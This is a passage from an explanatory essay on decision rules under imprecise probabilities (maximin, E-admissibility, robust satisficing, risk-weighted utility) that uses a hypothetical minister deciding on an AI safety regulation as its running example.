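The bet on tails is better than the sure payment if the probability of heads is below about 41%, and the mixed bet is better if it is above 35%. So for every probability, at least one of the bets is better than the sure payment, which is therefore not E-admissible. But neither bet is better than the sure payment for every probability, so the sure payment is maximal. Maximin also selects it, because its lowest expected utility is 2.35 and the mixed bet's is 2.28. A cautious person can therefore choose an option that is not the best on any probability she considers possible.

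Troffaes points out that the permissive rules have the advantage that the set of options they permit can only shrink as the range of probabilities narrows. Maximin, by contrast, usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. But the minister learns from the permissive rules only that she may adopt or reject the invented policy, which she could reasonably have worked out without them. In a thesis that applies such rules to climate policy, Seamus Bradley calls his conclusions "largely negative", because decisions under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

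### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga argues that imprecise credences are irrational because no acceptable rule connects them to action. He offers you two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Together, they gain you $5 whether or not it rains. You know in advance that he will offer B straight after A, and your opinion about H stays the same.

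Anyone with a sharp credence in H will accept at least one bet, because A is worth taking if that credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. Suppose instead that your credence runs from 10% to 80%. You may refuse A, because some functions in your set give H a probability of 80%, and you may refuse B, because others give it 10%. E-admissibility therefore lets you refuse both and miss a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

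Governments can make the same mistake. Suppose the minister adopts the invented policy, as E-admissibility permits. She soon considers repealing it, which would save 5 of the 10 units it costs and return the probability of catastrophe to p. Repeal is better if p is below 1%, so the rule permits that too. If she repeals it, she will have paid 5 units for nothing, which is worse than never adopting the policy, whatever p is.

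Elga considers several versions of the reply that she should make her later choices fit her earlier ones. In one, she narrows her credence whenever she acts, so refusing A leaves her with a credence in H of at least 60%, and she then accepts B. But on that view, putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket should make her more confident of rain, though she has learned nothing about the weather. In other versions, she sticks to a plan or judges the two choices as a sequence. Elga answers that once she has refused A, the money at stake in B is exactly what it would have been if nobody had offered her A. If she cares only about money, she has no reason to treat the two cases differently. This answer works better for gamblers than for ministers, because companies invest on the expectation that governments will keep to their plans, and breaking a plan has disadvantages of its own.

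Another reply is that the argument doesn't apply to stricter rules. Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga's reasoning covers only permissive rules such as E-admissibility, and leaves out how your choice about one bet affects the value of the other. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the case for maximin. If you have accepted A, you will accept B, because having both bets guarantees you $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If you have refused A, you will refuse B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50. You can foresee this when Elga offers you A, so you are choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and you accept both bets.

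Elga concedes this in his errata, but Mahtani doesn't think it rescues imprecise credences. You have to predict how you will respond to B, and she argues that people with imprecise credences typically can't. If someone offers you a bet at a price well inside your range, you may accept or refuse on a whim and do the opposite five minutes later. Planning or judging whole sequences doesn't require such predictions, so Mahtani thinks those proposals survive her objection, though they still have to answer Elga's. Her point is persuasive about individuals, but a minister who has publicly committed her department to maximin could predict its decisions quite well.

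One can also deny that refusing both bets is irrational. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. They also argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if his argument worked, a similar one would show that we can always rank any two goods, such as a career in law and a career in music. That conclusion seems too strong to follow from an argument about two bets. According to the same entry, imprecise credences might accurately model what people believe even if we had no good decision rule for them. This is a fair defence of the model, but it does not help someone who has to decide what to do.

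### Good enough over a wide range

Robust satisficing is a way of choosing an option that is good enough rather than the best. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for seeking a good enough result. In the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's version, the minister first decides what result she can accept, and then chooses the option that achieves it over the widest range of possible errors in her estimates.

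Suppose she can accept an expected loss of up to 100 units. Her expected loss stays within that limit for p up to 10% without the policy and up to 18% with it, so she should adopt the policy. If she could accept a loss of only 15 units, p could be as high as 1.5% without the policy but only 1% with it, so she should reject it. Her choice changes at an acceptable loss of 20 units, which is the expected loss of both options when p is 2%.

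With this rule, she doesn't have to weight the values in the range. It suits bridge design, where the required load is fairly clear. The acceptable loss is much less clear for extinction, and where she sets it can determine which action she chooses. The rule also leads to the same action whether probabilities between 10% and 18% are quite plausible or hardly credible.

### Waiting for better evidence

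The minister may be able to put off the decision while researchers try to narrow the range. Suppose she has equal credence that p is 0.1% and that it is 25%, and a year's research would reveal which is right. If she adopts the policy now, her expected utility is −72.75. If she waits, she will adopt it only if p turns out to be 25%, and her expected utility is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−135) = −68

so waiting is worth 4.75 units. This assumes that the policy will work just as well in a year. If companies meanwhile release systems that nobody can recall, she may lose some of its benefit. A loss of more than about 7.6% of the benefit would make it better to act now. If she had only 10% credence that p is 25%, however, waiting would be better unless it cost her more than about two thirds of the benefit.

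People often say that because extinction is irreversible, we should act before we are sure. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about building on wild land, which we can do later but can't easily undo. The argument supports keeping options open, which may mean acting or waiting. Suppose the rules cost 1 unit in the first year and 9 after that, and the minister can repeal them without further cost. If she adopts them for a year and then reviews them, her expected utility is about −68.5, which is better than waiting if a year's delay would lose even 1% of the policy's benefit. But regulation can also do irreversible harm, for example by delaying a medicine that would have saved patients' lives.

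Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. The testers' findings would not change the decision on this policy for either Carol or Sam, the invented forecasters who disagreed about those findings, because Carol's credence in catastrophe would stay above the 2% threshold and Sam's below it whatever the testers found. The findings might still teach them a lot about AI.

I.J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision for people with sharp credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dilation partly undermines this result when credences are imprecise, and Elga's errata mention that someone who follows maximin may even pay to avoid relevant information. In White's painted coin example, a £1 bet on heads has an expected value of 50p before you look, but looking dilates your credence, and under maximin you would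 then refuse the bet. A maximin follower who can foresee this should pay up to 50p not to look. A rule that might lead a minister to pay to avoid evidence is a poor basis for policy, although cases like the painted coin may be rare in practice.

### Aversion to risk

A person can dislike risk even when she knows every probability exactly. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory for such people. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who values each new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50, but it seems reasonable for her to prefer the first.

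For an option with two possible outcomes, Buchak's formula is

value = worse outcome + R(probability of the better outcome) × (better − worse)

where R is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = x^1.5, an even chance gets a weight of only 0.35, and Sheila values the risky trip at about 35 species.

A minister with this second attitude to risk would adopt the invented policy if p were above about 1.3%, rather than 2%. Risk aversion favours the policy because catastrophe is the worst outcome in the example. Pettigrew shows that the result can be very different if another outcome is worse.

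He considers longtermists, who think our most urgent task is to make the very long-run future go well. In his model, extinction within a century has a probability of 1% and a utility close to zero. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that humanity has a billion years of great happiness, and a 1 in 10 million chance that it has a billion years of misery. He assumes the misery would be exactly as bad as the happiness would be good. Otherwise the future is middling. Preventing extinction makes all the other futures proportionally more likely. Doing so is clearly worthwhile on ordinary expected utility, because the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one.

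With R(x) = x^1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million and the weight on the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million, nearly five times as much. Pettigrew concludes that a moderately risk-averse person with these values should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end for humanity over one that tries to prevent extinction.

He doesn't recommend this, and says he doesn't know what we should conclude. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject either the values or the theory of risk. It also depends on numbers that nobody can check. A person with this attitude to risk would again prefer to prevent extinction if the happy future also contained art, science and other goods that made it more than 2.5 times as valuable, or if enough of the money went towards making the future better and not just longer. Still, the model shows that a longtermist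 can't defend spending on AI safety just by saying we should be cautious.

Pettigrew also thinks that people who choose for others should give extra weight to those who are most risk-averse. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. But he does not give the most cautious person a veto. He allows that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some citizens would reasonably refuse the risk. A minister who accepts this view has a reason to be more cautious when choosing for the public than when choosing for herself, as long as she knows which option is the cautious one.

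### When the policy adds a danger

That may be unclear even if extinction is the worst outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. Suppose the minister's rules halve the existing danger, but also drive some of the work to less careful developers abroad, which adds a probability q of catastrophe. The expected utility of the policy is then

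−10 − 500p − 1,000q

and she should adopt it only if p/2 − q is more than 1%. With p at 5%, for example, q has to be below 1.5%.

If she has no sharp credence in either danger, she needs a range for q as well, say 0 to 15%. The policy's lowest expected utility is now −285, compared with −250 for doing nothing, so she would reject it under maximin. She would also reject it under minimax regret, because its maximum regret is 159.5 units, compared with 115 for doing nothing. If the upper limit for q were 5%, she would adopt the policy under both rules. If it were 11%, she would adopt it under maximin but reject it under minimax regret.

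A regulator can't choose the cautious option just by looking at the highest estimate of the danger from AI. She also has to estimate an upper limit on the danger her own rules could create, and the evidence for that limit may be even weaker. Opponents who warn that the rules would backfire need an estimate of that danger too.

### When the rules agree

The choice between rules matters only if the range for p crosses the policy's threshold. If the evidence ruled out any p below 5%, then under every rule in the table, she should adopt the original policy, with no added danger. A follower of Savage and a defender of imprecise credences could then agree on the policy while still disagreeing about belief.

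A policy that halves the probability of catastrophe, p, and costs c units is worth adopting when p is above c/500. It is therefore worth adopting even on the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% if it costs less than 0.5 units, and not worth adopting even on the worried group's estimate of 25% if it costs more than 125. Between those costs, the choice can depend on which rule the minister follows. Evidence that narrowed the range of estimates to between 1% and 10% would limit the disagreement to policies costing between 5 and 50 units. The minister could also look for a cheaper policy with the same effect, which might be easier than persuading the forecasters to agree.
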